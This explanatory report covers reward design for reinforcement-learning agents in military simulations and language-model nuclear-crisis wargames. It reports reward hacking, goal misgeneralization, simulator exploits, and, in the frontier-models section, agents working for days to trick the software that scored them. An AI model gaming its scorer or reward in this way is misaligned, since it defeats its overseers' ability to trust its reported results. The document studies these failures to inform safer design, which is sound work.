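No choice of potential can correct a wrong final reward either. An agent that earns its final reward only for holding the river still prefers plan D, and potential-based rewards may just help it find that plan sooner.

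### When the reward itself is wrong

A trained agent can behave badly even when its reward is right. Learning may have stopped at a poor policy, or the agent may have learned a goal that matched the reward only during training. These faults and a wrong reward each need a different repair, so it helps to define a wrong reward precisely.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, describe reward hacking as a case in which optimizing an imperfect written reward leads to poor results on the true one, meaning the reward that captures what people actually want. They call a pair of rewards *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

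$$J_{\text{written}}(\pi) < J_{\text{written}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

where *J* is the expected total reward. In other words, switching from π to π′ raises the written score and lowers the true one. If only winning matters, the plain kill bonus is hackable, because moving from the quick win to the prolonged battle raises the written score from 15 to 28 and lowers the true one from 10 to 8.

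Leaving something out of a reward is sometimes harmless. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot is supposed to clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom is safe, provided the robot either always cleans a given room or never does.

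To see why that proviso matters, suppose one robot cleans only the attic, on six days out of ten, and another cleans the attic on five days out of ten and the kitchen every day. The reward for attic and bedroom gives the first robot 0.6 and the second 0.5, although the second does far more cleaning. Skalse and colleagues prove that, once policies can involve chance, any two rewards are hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. Potential-based bonuses leave the ranking unchanged because they shift every policy's score by the same amount.

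The definition is deliberately strict. A pair of rewards counts as hackable if a harmful switch between policies exists, even if training never finds it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) narrows the comparison to two policies, the best one under the current written reward and a trusted reference policy, and proves under its assumptions that the pair of rewards is not hackable between them. A staff could similarly compare an agent's plan with one written by its own officers.

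According to a summary by Skalse and colleagues, Pan and colleagues built imperfect rewards for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. In some experiments, the true score and the written score rose together at first, then the true score suddenly collapsed while the written score kept rising. An engineer who stopped checking after the first good results would have missed the collapse.

Some exploits come from the simulator. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed scoring rules from environments with bugs or missing constraints, though it calls the boundary fuzzy. If Blue's simulator lets artillery fire without using ammunition, the agent may win by shelling the far bank for three days. The designer should fix this by limiting the ammunition in the simulator, not by rewriting the reward.

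### When learning stops too early

Training usually improves a policy in small steps, so it can stop at a *local optimum*, a policy that every small change makes worse. Suppose Blue's agent has learned to hold the river with troops only, which passes the success test 68% of the time. Destroying the bridges without moving troops to the fords lowers that to 60%, and moving the troops without destroying the bridges lowers it to 55%. Doing both raises it to 81%. An agent that tries one change at a time will keep its current plan, even though its reward is correct.

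An earlier Generals.io agent may have got stuck like this. Straka and colleagues report that its developers found that, without intermediate rewards, training settled on overly aggressive play that opponents could exploit. A version with potential-based shaping won 71.9% of games against the version without it. The 2026 agent reached superhuman play with only a win-or-loss reward and a much faster simulator, which suggests that the earlier failure came from the training.

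An engineer who misreads such a failure may start adjusting a reward that was fine, when more training, easier starting positions or a well-chosen potential would be better remedies. An engineer can also make the opposite mistake and keep a bad reward, because a weak learner can hide its flaws. An agent that has never discovered the prolonged battle will win quickly, but its behaviour may change abruptly when the training method improves.

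### When the agent learns a different goal

An agent trained successfully on a correct reward may still pursue a different goal in a new situation. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

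This is called *goal misgeneralization*. The agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue a goal that was only correlated with the reward in training. The reward never favoured reaching the end of the level over collecting the coin, so correcting it would change nothing.

In another of their experiments, which is closer to warfare, an agent collected keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although it had no use for the extras. A planning agent trained in simulations where ammunition was always short could hoard it in the same way when supplies are plentiful.

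Varying the training environments helps, but the amount of variation needed differs from task to task. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. In a maze with cheese in one corner, however, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over a fairly large area before the agent stopped relying on the corner. A designer also has to guess which accidental pattern in the training environments the agent might rely on, in order to vary it.

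Langosco and colleagues expect agents to pick up substitute goals that are easier to learn than the real one, partly because these goals offer more frequent feedback. Intermediate rewards also make feedback more frequent, so an agent shaped with kill bonuses may keep pursuing kills in situations it never met in training, even if the bonuses had the potential-based form. The theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns the best policy in the environment where the agent earns the reward.

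### Evidence from frontier models

Engineers can often tell these faults apart by using the reward function to score the behaviour they wanted. If that behaviour earns less than what the agent did, the reward is wrong. If it earns more and the agent still fails in training, learning has stopped too early. If the agent succeeds in training but competently does something else afterwards, it has probably learned a different goal.

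Outsiders can't easily run these checks on the newest language models because they rarely see the rewards used in training. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research found OpenAI agents working for days to trick the software that scored them. Training may have rewarded agents whenever a scorer accepted their answers, including when they had deceived it. Alternatively, passing the scorer and solving the task may always have gone together in training but not in the evaluation.

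The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants the companies to investigate which "motives" lay behind the most serious ones and how training and deployment produced them. Without those answers, a defence ministry that buys such a model can't know whether rewriting the model's instructions would remove the behaviour.

### Whether an agent wants its reward

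One can object that this discussion confuses a training signal with a desire. A reward adjusts the agent's neural network during training, and the finished agent may never receive another. On this view, an agent trained on kill bonuses has kept the habits that training strengthened, but it need not want the bonuses or even the kills.

The experiments with CoinRun and keys support much of this objection. Langosco and colleagues conclude that training an agent on a reward does not guarantee that the agent will pursue it. So a staff can't predict an agent's behaviour just by reading its reward function, and a flawed reward will not always produce the worst behaviour it permits.

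But the reward still determines which habits training strengthens. If prolonged battles earn 28 and quick wins earn 15, successful training will strengthen the habit of prolonging battles, whether or not the agent has anything resembling a wish. The objection is also weaker for an agent that plans by searching, because it calculates each plan's score when it decides and picks the highest, so the written score directly determines its choice.

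### Intermediate rewards for the river crossing

Blue's staff might add 0.02 to the agent's reward for each Red vehicle destroyed, so that 50 vehicles count as much as passing the success test.

| Plan | Chance that *S* = 1 | Red vehicles destroyed | Expected reward with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: strike the assembly area in a town | 0.72 | 60 | 1.92 |
| B: drop the bridges and hold the bank | 0.81 | 15 | 1.11 |
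| C: hold with troops only | 0.68 | 25 | 1.18 |
| D: strike headquarters and air defences across the border | 0.55 | 45 | 1.45 |

The rules of engagement already exclude A and D, and the agent chooses C over B. C destroys 10 more vehicles than B, but it results in 12 more Blue deaths and lowers the chance of success by 13 percentage points. The hard limits exclude the two most dangerous plans, but the bonus still leads the agent to choose the worse of the remaining two. Any bonus above 0.013 per vehicle has this effect.

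If the staff puts the same bonus into potential-based form, the agent loses it again at hour 72 and B comes first again. A better potential would be an officer's estimate, in each situation, of the chance that *S* will be 1. Klassen notes that learning becomes easy when the potential equals the true value of each state, so a rough estimate of that value is a sensible choice. If Red brings bridging trucks forward and the estimate falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the agent loses 0.2 at once instead of getting no feedback until the end. Shooting at trucks that Red has parked as bait can't raise the agent's total, because the agent later loses whatever it gains from a higher estimate.

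The staff should also vary where Red tries to cross. If every simulated attack comes over the northern bridge, the agent can earn full reward by guarding that bridge, and may keep guarding it while a real brigade crosses further south. The different results for the coin and the cheese suggest that no fixed share of varied training runs is always enough, so the staff has to test the agent on crossing sites left out of training.

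## Reward choices in defence reinforcement-learning studies

Defence researchers have trained agents in simulated combat for more than two decades. Dahl (2000), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Behaviour in Simulations*, treated formal combat simulations as two-player zero-sum games. In later studies, researchers have mostly based rewards on wins, kills and losses. The best-documented experiments date from 2021 or earlier, and learning algorithms have since improved, so the results are weak evidence of what agents can do now. The problems with the rewards are less dated, because a better algorithm maximizes a faulty reward more thoroughly.

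### RAND's planner for attacking air defences

In *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues at RAND (2020) built a prototype planner for simplified attacks on surface-to-air missile sites. It ran in a combat simulator that is standard in the US Defense Department. Its agents learned to cooperate, with strike aircraft exploiting the effects of a jammer or decoy on the missile site.

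The rewards caused trouble. In one case, the planner scored better by declining to strike. A simplified reward with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose destroying the site earns 1, losing the aircraft costs *c*, and staying at home earns 0. If a strike succeeds with probability *p* and otherwise loses the aircraft, it is worth attempting only when

$$p - c(1 - p) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{c}{1 + c}$$

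With *c* at 4, the strike needs an 80% chance of success to be worth attempting. An agent succeeds far less often early in training, so it may learn to stay at home before it learns how to strike.

The value of *c* also determines how much risk the planner accepts. A commander might accept a 60% chance of success if the missile site is delaying a whole campaign, but insist on 95% for a routine raid. Those thresholds correspond to *c* values of 1.5 and 19. RAND's planner had no setting for acceptable risk, and with a reward like this one, somebody would have to change *c* and retrain the agent for each kind of mission.

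In another case, the aircraft flew in circles just out of the missile site's range. This avoided two penalties, one for being near the site and one for flying away from the goal. Unlike RAND's team, the designers of the simulated cyclist had not penalized moving away from the goal. More specific rewards can rule out such behaviour, but RAND's became so specialized that they approached a rule-based system, in which people write the tactics themselves, leaving much less reason to use a learning agent.

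With a later algorithm, a single aircraft succeeded in 96% of 10,000 simulated runs. The margin of error is less than half a percentage point, but it applies only to the simulator. Zhang and colleagues note that air forces have flown very few real missions against air defences compared with the data that machine learning normally needs, and that nearly all of those missions succeeded. A planner can't learn much about failure from those records. The report recommends carefully designing reward functions so that they "accurately capture risk and intent".

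### Three rewards for simulated fighters

*Calculated Moves* (Toubman, 2020) reports a more systematic comparison, which Toubman and his colleagues first published in the conference paper *Rewarding Air Combat Behavior in Training Simulations* (2015). Two Red fighters learned to defeat one Blue fighter that followed a script. The learning program assembled a script for Red from a list of rules, and each rule's weight affected how likely the program was to select it. After each encounter, it raised or lowered the weights of the rules it had used.

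The first reward was 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, so the feedback depended on luck. A well-aimed missile could miss, and the program would then lower the weights of rules that were working.

The second reward, which Toubman calls the domain reward, gave some credit for a good loss and a little extra for an efficient win. If Red fires *m* of its eight missiles and the encounter lasts a fraction τ of the ten minutes allowed, Red receives

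$$r_{\text{loss}} = \tfrac{1}{8}\cdot\tfrac{m}{8} + \tfrac{1}{8}\,\tau \qquad r_{\text{win}} = \tfrac{3}{4} + \tfrac{1}{8}\max\!\big(0,\,1 - \tfrac{m}{7}\big) + \tfrac{1}{8}(1 - \tau)$$

A losing team scores higher if it survives longer and fires more missiles, while a winning team scores higher if it wins quickly and fires few. The best loss scores 0.25 and the worst win 0.75, so Red always does better by winning. Many rewards that combine wins with points don't guarantee this.

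The third reward used each missile's probability of destroying its target instead of the random outcome. In Toubman's simulator, a missile that reaches its target after flying up to 50 km always destroys it, and the probability falls to zero at 80 km. When a missile reached its target, the shooter received that probability as a reward and the encounter continued as if the missile had failed. The next missile's probability was multiplied by the reward still available, out of a total of 1. For example, a missile with a 0.1 probability gives a reward of 0.1, leaving 0.9, so a following missile with a 0.8 probability gives 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

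If Red fired both missiles, its total is 0.82, which is the chance that at least one would have destroyed the target. If Blue fired the first missile and Red the second, Red's total is 0.72, which is the chance that Red would have scored the first kill. The third reward therefore has essentially the same goal as the first, but it does not penalise a good script for an unlucky miss.

| Reward | Final win rate | Encounters before the turning point |
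|---|---|---|
| Win or loss | 63.5% | 27.8 |
| Domain reward | 62.5% | 30.4 |
| Kill probability | 71.5% | 26.9 |

These figures are averages over four scenarios, with 150 training runs for each combination of reward and scenario. The turning point measures how quickly Red learned. The kill-probability reward gave the highest win rate in every scenario, and the win rates for the other two rewards were not statistically significantly different.

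Toubman thinks that the added terms for time and missiles made the domain reward worse. His learning rule suggests a further explanation. After an encounter with reward *r*, the program changed the weights of the rules it had used by

$$\max\big(100(r - 0.5),\; -25\big)$$

Any reward of 0.25 or less lowers the rule weights by 25 points. Every loss under the domain reward falls in that range, so a team that fought for nine minutes and fired all its missiles received the same correction as a team that Blue shot down at once. The domain reward's only effect was to strengthen winning rules less, by 25 to 50 points instead of always 50. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether partial credit helps.

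The same rule makes the third reward's success harder to interpret. Under the first reward, a script that wins with probability *p* gains 50 points after a win and loses 25 after a loss, an average of 75*p* − 25, which is positive when *p* is above one third. If the script receives a steady reward of *p*, its weights rise only when *p* is above one half. The kill-probability reward therefore stopped strengthening scripts that win between a third and half of the time. Some of the eight-point gain may come from this stricter standard, and the rest from steadier feedback.

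The relative size of reward terms also matters in a 2018 air-combat study by Leuenberger and Wiering, which Toubman reviews. The agent earned 5 points for each bullet that hit its opponent, and five hits destroyed the opponent. It lost 25 points if the opponent destroyed it. It also earned up to 0.1 points per step for altitude, to encourage it to stay in the air. Before discounting, 250 steps at the maximum altitude earn as much as destroying the opponent, so an agent in a long enough encounter might score well by climbing to that altitude and staying there.

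The best-known result of the period came from AlphaDogfight, a competition held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) reports that the winning agent, by Heron Systems, beat an experienced Air Force pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. Lockheed Martin's agent, which earned extra rewards for getting close to its opponent and pointing at it, finished second. A dogfight has one opponent, a clear winner and a duration of minutes, so a reward for winning leaves out much less of what matters than it would in a campaign.

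### Small ground battles at the Naval Postgraduate School

At the US Naval Postgraduate School, Boron and Darken (2020) trained agents to attack a stationary defender in battles as small as two units against one. Depending on the discount factor, the agents learned to apply either *mass*, concentrating forces for a decisive blow, or *economy of force*, using no more force than a task needs.

The discount factor γ can change an agent's tactics. Suppose one unit can attack at once and earn 60 points, or wait five turns for a second unit and earn 100. With γ at 0.95, the later attack is worth about 77 points, so the agent waits. With γ at 0.85, it is worth about 44, so the agent attacks alone. Engineers often choose γ to make training work and may not realize that their choice also affects tactics.

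*Using Convolution Neural Networks to Develop Robust Combat Behaviors Through Reinforcement Learning* (Cannon and Goericke, 2021) extended these experiments to varied starting positions, terrain and unit types. In its wargame, Blue's score rises by 1 for each point of strength Red loses and falls by 2 for each point of strength Blue loses.

In the simplest battle, two Blue units with a strength of 100 each attack one Red unit of the same strength. Blue does best by moving both units next to Red at the same time. Red fires first and reduces Blue's strength by 50, which lowers Blue's score by 100 points. Blue's units then fire together and destroy Red, which earns 100 points. The final score is 0, the same as if Blue had never attacked. An agent that maximized this score would gain nothing from a perfect attack and lose points with a clumsy one, so it could easily learn to avoid attacking,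 much as RAND's planner did.

Cannon and Goericke's training reward avoids this by ignoring any turn in which Blue's score is negative and multiplying the score in other turns by the share of Blue's force still alive. The perfect attack then earns 100 × 150/200 = 75. But this can also reward a bad battle. Suppose Blue loses one whole unit in one turn, for −200 points, and destroys Red in a later turn, for +100. The game score is −100 but the reward is 50, so the agent prefers this battle to staying away.

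Training runs with the same reward also produced different tactics. In the version with fixed starting positions, three of five agents began to play perfectly after a few thousand steps. Another learned to play perfectly and then got worse at around 600,000 steps, and the fifth only attacked with one unit. When the researchers moved the whole formation around the map, only one of five agents played all ten test battles perfectly after 5 million steps. An engineer who trains a single agent and dislikes its tactics can't tell from that run whether the reward is at fault.

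### The US Army's artificial commanders

At the US Army Research Laboratory, Goecks and colleagues trained one agent to command Blue in TigerClaw, a battle built in StarCraft II. The agent earned 10 points for each crossing and each kill. They ran the trained agent 100 times and compared it with a human player who fought 10 battles. The agent scored slightly higher and lost fewer units. Ten battles by one person are a small baseline, and the scoring favoured the agent because it had trained on the same points.

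They also built the scenario in OpSim, a military simulator, with this reward.

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Red unit destroyed | +1 |
| Red unit damaged | +0.5 |
| Blue unit damaged | −0.5 |
| Blue unit destroyed | −1 |
| Each step | −0.01 for each kilometre from the goal |

The last term pushes units forward. A unit that waits 10 km from the goal for ten steps loses 1 point, the same penalty as being destroyed by Red. If ten steps is a short time in the simulator, this term strongly favours hurrying.

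After 212,000 simulated battles, the agent preserved its force much better than a commander that followed rules written by military experts. Average Blue casualties fell from about 4 to 0.4, and Red casualties rose from 5.4 to 8.4. The agent fought with its most lethal units, including Abrams tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles, and kept vulnerable ones out of the battle.

This is a sensible tactic, but the total reward is puzzling. The researchers tested the version of the agent with the highest average reward in training, 195. Destroying 8 units accounts for only 8 of those points, and the distance term can only subtract. Most of the total presumably came from repeated damage or from crediting several units with the same event. The difference matters because an agent that repeatedly earns points for damaging the same unit has a reason to prolong the fight.

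In early experiments by Goecks and colleagues, an agent learned to send armoured units across terrain that was supposed to be impassable. The exploit was not visible in the reward, and the researchers warn that engineers often discover such exploits only when they study the trained agent's behaviour. They suggest using learning agents to find faults in simulators, which is a good use for agents that are not meant to be deployed.

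Trained agents also sacrificed units whenever this raised the final reward. The researchers penalized losses, but found the penalty hard to balance against the other goals. In TigerClaw, for example, losing one unit subtracts 10 points and getting two others across the river bed adds 20, so sacrificing one unit to get two across yields a net gain of 10. A human commander might make the same trade, but would probably want to know which unit would be lost and whether its crew could be rescued.

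### The studies compared

| Study | What earned reward | What the agents did | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toubman | Winning, with or without credit for time and missiles, or kill probability | Won 62.5% to 71.5% of encounters | The reward function |
| Zhang and colleagues | Success against missile sites, with penalties for danger and for flying away | Declined to strike, or circled | More specialized rewards and a later algorithm |
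| Boron and Darken | Results of small attacks, discounted at different rates | Applied mass or economy of force | The discount factor |
| Cannon and Goericke | Turns with a positive score, scaled by Blue's surviving force | Often attacked together, but sometimes with one unit | Starting positions, terrain and Red's behaviour |
| Goecks and colleagues, StarCraft II | Crossings and kills, minus retreats and losses | Slightly outscored a human player | The game's own score, replaced with points for ground and kills |
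| Goecks and colleagues, OpSim | Damage and kills, minus losses and distance from the goal | Kept vulnerable units out of the battle | The simulator's interface, so that agents could learn in it |

### What the rewards left out

None of these rewards counts civilian deaths, the risk of escalation or a political aim. The simulator's rules determine when the fighting stops. Toubman's encounters end when a missile destroys its target or after ten minutes, and Cannon and Goericke's battles end after 20 turns unless one side loses all its units first.

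The omissions were reasonable for most of these projects. Toubman was developing opponents for pilots to train against, and civilians matter little in an exercise about missile range. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (Gorton, Strand and Brathen, 2024) also focuses on pilot training, where simulated aircraft tend to behave unrealistically. The ground-combat researchers wanted to know whether agents could learn tactics at all, and adding a negotiation or a town full of civilians would have made failures harder to explain.

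Even for pilot training, a reward for winning is a substitute for the real goal. Toubman suggests that the most desirable behaviour for a simulated opponent may be whatever has the most training value. An opponent that shoots down every trainee in the first minute always wins but probably teaches them very little.

The omissions become more serious if the same software helps to plan real operations, which may take little further work. OpSim already connects to the Army's command software, and Goecks and colleagues present their agents as early work on tools for commanders. Adding a penalty for civilian deaths would not be enough unless engineers also changed the simulator and what the agent observes. OpSim's agent observes 17 quantities, such as its location, ammunition, fuel and distance from the goal, none of which concerns civilians. If the simulator contains no civilians, the penalty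 never applies. If it contains some that the agent can't observe, the agent can learn to be more cautious in general but can't avoid a particular crowded street.

### A borrowed reward at the river

Blue's staff could reuse an existing reward for the river crossing. The table below rates the plans using the score from Cannon and Goericke's wargame, with each vehicle and each soldier killed counted as one point of strength. The last column uses their training reward and assumes that Blue has 1,500 soldiers and that gains and losses always fall in different turns.

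| Plan | Game score | Training reward |
|---|---|---|
| A: strike the assembly area in a town | 52 | 59.8 |
| B: drop the bridges and hold the bank | −1 | 14.9 |
| C: hold with troops only | −15 | 24.7 |
| D: strike headquarters and air defences across the border | 35 | 44.9 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

The rules of engagement exclude A and D. B and C both score below zero, so an agent that maximizes the game score does nothing, and the Red brigade crosses the river. An agent that maximizes the training reward chooses C, which loses 12 more Blue lives than B and is less likely to hold. Neither agent picks B, which has the best chance of passing the commander's test. The officers wrote these rewards to teach agents to attack a stationary defender, and the rewards give no value to keeping Red on the far bank.

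### Work since 2022

*Hierarchical, Discontinuous Agent Reinforcement Learning Rewards in Complex Military-Oriented Environments* (Newton, Ballinger and colleagues, 2022) investigates agents with separable rewards, which can rank their goals in a hierarchy and reorder them when priorities change. The work aims to produce varied, believable opponents for games and training. The same idea could give a planning agent something like the risk setting that RAND's planner lacked, provided the agent has trained under enough different rankings.

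Other studies divide the command task between several levels. Black and Darken (2023) took this approach in *Scaling intelligent agent combat behaviors through hierarchical reinforcement learning* because learning agents had not yet reached human level in the long, complex tasks typical of combat simulation. That is no longer true, at least for simpler war games, since the Generals.io agent of 2026 outplayed the best humans without any intermediate rewards. Computing speed explains some of the change. The Army's StarCraft experiments ran 8 million training steps a day, while the Generals.io simulator can produce that many turns in a fifth of a second.

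A hierarchy of agents also needs a reward at every level. Designers have to build the purpose of each task into the lower agent's reward, as a commander explains the intent behind an order. Otherwise the agent will carry on even when the task is no longer useful.

An agent that plays Red may need a different kind of reward, because Blue's planners want to see attacks they haven't thought of as well as attacks that usually succeed. A *curiosity reward* encourages unfamiliar attacks by giving the agent a higher score for reaching situations it predicts poorly. Like most intermediate rewards, it can change which plan scores best, but that does little harm when the agent's job is to surprise Blue's staff in a simulator. It would be a poor reward for the agent that plans Blue's own operation, because it gives that agent a reason to experiment.

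RAND's advice has become more cautious. RAND's *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* compares reinforcement learning with older operations research methods for planning routes into enemy airspace. The older methods also need an objective, such as minimizing time within range of enemy missiles, so switching to them does not avoid the problem of writing one. *Risk Assessment of Reinforcement Learning AI Systems* (Bunch, Hou and colleagues, 2024) advises the Defense Department to consider narrow AI for smaller problems before pursuing broad AI for complex ones. An officer can more easily check the objective of a small problem, which supports this advice, but the planner that declined to strike did so on a highly simplified mission.

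Recent studies vary in how far their rewards have moved beyond kills and losses. A 2024 study still used the TigerClaw points, but in the 2026 South Korean work on fire support, extra destruction no longer counts as success.

Greco (2026) presents ACE, an air-combat research framework for testing reward shaping, observations and rules for ending an episode in simple environments before moving to realistic physics. It applies the same tests to several learning algorithms, which makes it easier to tell whether a change in behaviour comes from the reward or the training method. Similar tests for ground operations would need scenarios with civilians, a border and an enemy government that can escalate.

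## Whether agents told to win escalate

In the 1980s, analysts at RAND built the RAND Strategy Assessment System, a war game in which computer programs could stand in for the American and Soviet leaderships. Each leadership was a set of written rules, which included its political objectives and the conditions under which it would escalate (Davis, Bankes and Kahan, 1986). The analysts wrote several versions of each leadership, some more cautious than others, and nicknamed the American ones Sams and the Soviet ones Ivans. If an Ivan used nuclear weapons, an analyst could look up the rule that led to the decision.

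Nobody can look up such a rule in a language model. A model may escalate because of the goal in its instructions, the way the game scores a retreat or a stalemate, the moves and time available, or a disposition it acquired in training. Experiments since 2023 have produced plenty of escalation, but most can't separate these causes.

### Goals written into country profiles

In *War and Peace (WarAgent)*, Hua, Fan and colleagues (2023) had language models play the great powers of 1914 under disguised names. Each country's profile included a key policy, such as overtaking Britain or building two warships for every one a rival built. The prompts led each model to identify allies, then enemies, then actions. It could wait, mobilize, declare war, send messages, or make alliances, non-intervention treaties and peace agreements. It could offer compensation or accept part of an ultimatum only through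 messages.

A world war broke out in every simulation. In seven runs with GPT-4, Austria-Hungary and Serbia always went to war, and no country made peace. But the United States, whose policy was to protect its wealth and stay out of conflicts, signed at least one non-intervention treaty in every run. It used the same model and could take the same actions as the other countries, so its goal probably influenced its behavior, although its geography and history also differed.

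In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran a game with eight fictional nations over 14 simulated days. In each run, one model played all eight nations and chose from 27 actions, ranging from disarmament to nuclear attack. The game had no win condition, but some nations had aggressive goals. Orange, for example, wanted its historic borders back "by all available means, including military interventions". The table gives averages over ten runs of a scenario that began without any attack.

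| Model | Violent actions per run | Nuclear actions per run | Escalation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 0 | 9.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 11.4 | 1.2 | 20.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 6.0 | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4-Base | 16.3 | 20.4 | 19.1 |

The escalation score in the last column is a poor guide to danger, and the counts of violent and nuclear actions are more informative. GPT-4 has more than twice the score of Llama-2-Chat, although only Llama-2-Chat used nuclear weapons. The score is the sum of points for every action, from −2 for a de-escalatory one to 60 for a nuclear one, and GPT-4 took about three times as many actions.

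Rivera and colleagues call this scenario neutral, but the nations still had conflicting goals. The researchers acknowledge that they did not sufficiently study agents without such conflicts. A model that plays Orange and attacks a neighbour may simply be following its instructions.

### Payne's nuclear crises

In February 2026, Payne tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. On each turn, both leaders assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the opponent's capital and population. The program gave each action a value between −95 and 1,000 but showed the models only verbal descriptions.

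Territorial balance determined the winner, and each scenario included reasons to care about it. In one, allies would defect if the leader backed down. In another, whoever held more territory after 15 turns would win an entire mining concession. In a third, the leader was warned of an imminent attack and told that success required "decisive nuclear action".

Nine of the 21 games had no deadline apart from the 40-turn maximum, and the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. The win figures below exclude games that a model played against itself.

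| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Mean action value without a deadline | Mean action value with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

In 95% of the games, at least one side reached a value of 450, which Payne counts as tactical nuclear use. In 76%, at least one side reached 850, a threat against major cities. The 95% figure may somewhat overstate how often a side used a nuclear weapon, because it also counts sides that only made a threat at 850 or 950.

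All-out nuclear war, the last step on the scale at 1,000, occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident. The program sometimes raised a nuclear-level action by one to three steps to imitate a mishap, and it did this to GPT-5.2's already extreme choices of 725 and 950.

No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of choices. Payne suggests that training may make capitulation harder to learn than escalation, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

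### The effect of giving Red an objective

In September 2026, League and Dawson reported a very different result in War on the Rocks. They placed two nuclear-armed nations, Red and Blue, in a crisis over a long-standing border dispute. The players set their own agendas and described their moves freely instead of picking from a list. They avoided war over several turns but carried out nuclear demonstrations.

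League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, which tilted the balance slightly in its favour. The players again found ways out of the crisis, this time without demonstrations. Finally, League and Dawson gave Red the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

This is the most direct evidence that the objective matters. League and Dawson point out that either the missing goals or the free-form moves could explain the contrast with Payne's games. But all three of their own versions allowed free-form moves, so those can't explain why the third turned out differently from the first two.

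The weakness is that each version was played only a few times. Suppose League and Dawson had run the second version, without the objective, and the third, with it, three times each, and had seen nuclear use in every run of the third and none of the second. Even if the objective made no difference, three nuclear runs out of six would all fall in the third version one time in 20. League and Dawson hypothesize that escalation depends on a game's objectives and not on the model's disposition, but say that their runs can't settle it.

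The phrase "on its terms" in Red's objective also turns every compromise into a failure, including settlements in the bargaining range that both governments would prefer to war. An objective to end the dispute by an agreement that Red can accept might not have had the same effect. The result is therefore evidence about one kind of goal and doesn't show that agents are safer without goals.

### How the scoring treats withdrawal and stalemate

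Payne's rules would push even an agent with no particular disposition towards escalation. After each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gains territory in proportion to the gap. In a simplified version, Blue acts at level *a* and Red at level *b*. Blue gains *k* for each point of the gap and suffers harm *c* for each point of violence by either side, so its payoff is

$$k(a - b) - c(a + b)$$

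Raising *a* by one point changes Blue's payoff by *k* − *c*, whatever Red does. If *c* is greater than *k*, Blue does best at the bottom of the ladder. If *c* is smaller, Blue does best at the top, and so does Red. When both are at the top, neither gains territory, and both are worse off than if they had stayed at zero.

In Payne's victory rule, *c* is zero. The program reduces each side's forces after a battle, and a turn in which both sides use tactical nuclear weapons destroys about 23% of conventional forces. But those losses affect the result only through later turns, and civilian deaths don't affect it.

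Another rule favours using a nuclear weapon over threatening to use one. The program scores a threat against major cities as 350 until one side takes an action worth 450 or more in its own right, while a limited nuclear strike scores 450. Payne included this rule to separate signalling from use, but it also means that the first strike gains more ground than the most serious threat.

The models were not given these values, but they had the history of actions and outcomes, and the scenario text included a warning against backing down. Their refusal to concede anything may therefore have reflected a reasonable interpretation of the game, a third possible explanation alongside Payne's two.

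The game gave no credit for a stalemate either. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the alliance scenario, neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. After 40 turns the balance stood at −0.48, less than a tenth of what a knockout required. The game still recorded a winner and a loser, though two real governments might have called that outcome a success.

A reinforcement-learning agent trained on Payne's scoring would probably learn to escalate quickly, since it would have millions of games to discover which moves score well. The defence studies of trained agents can't confirm this, because they neither rewarded nor penalised escalation.

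### The list of moves and the deadline

Of Payne's 30 actions, 21 are more escalatory than the return to pre-crisis positions, and only eight are concessions. Most of the concessions are one-sided withdrawals, and only one includes proposing a ceasefire. A list like this also offers the model a nuclear strike on every turn. A player who can write its own moves can propose joint patrols or a shared customs post, but somebody then has to judge how the other side responds, and a lenient judge could make peace look easier to reach than it is.

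The deadline seems to have mattered a lot to GPT-5.2. On the last turn of the mining game, it was behind and reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover". It launched a limited nuclear strike and won. Half of the twelve deadline games ended within two turns of the deadline. Goodman and colleagues warned in 2020 that AI agents might gamble everything on a wargame's last turn. This is fairly good evidence that language models take such gambles.

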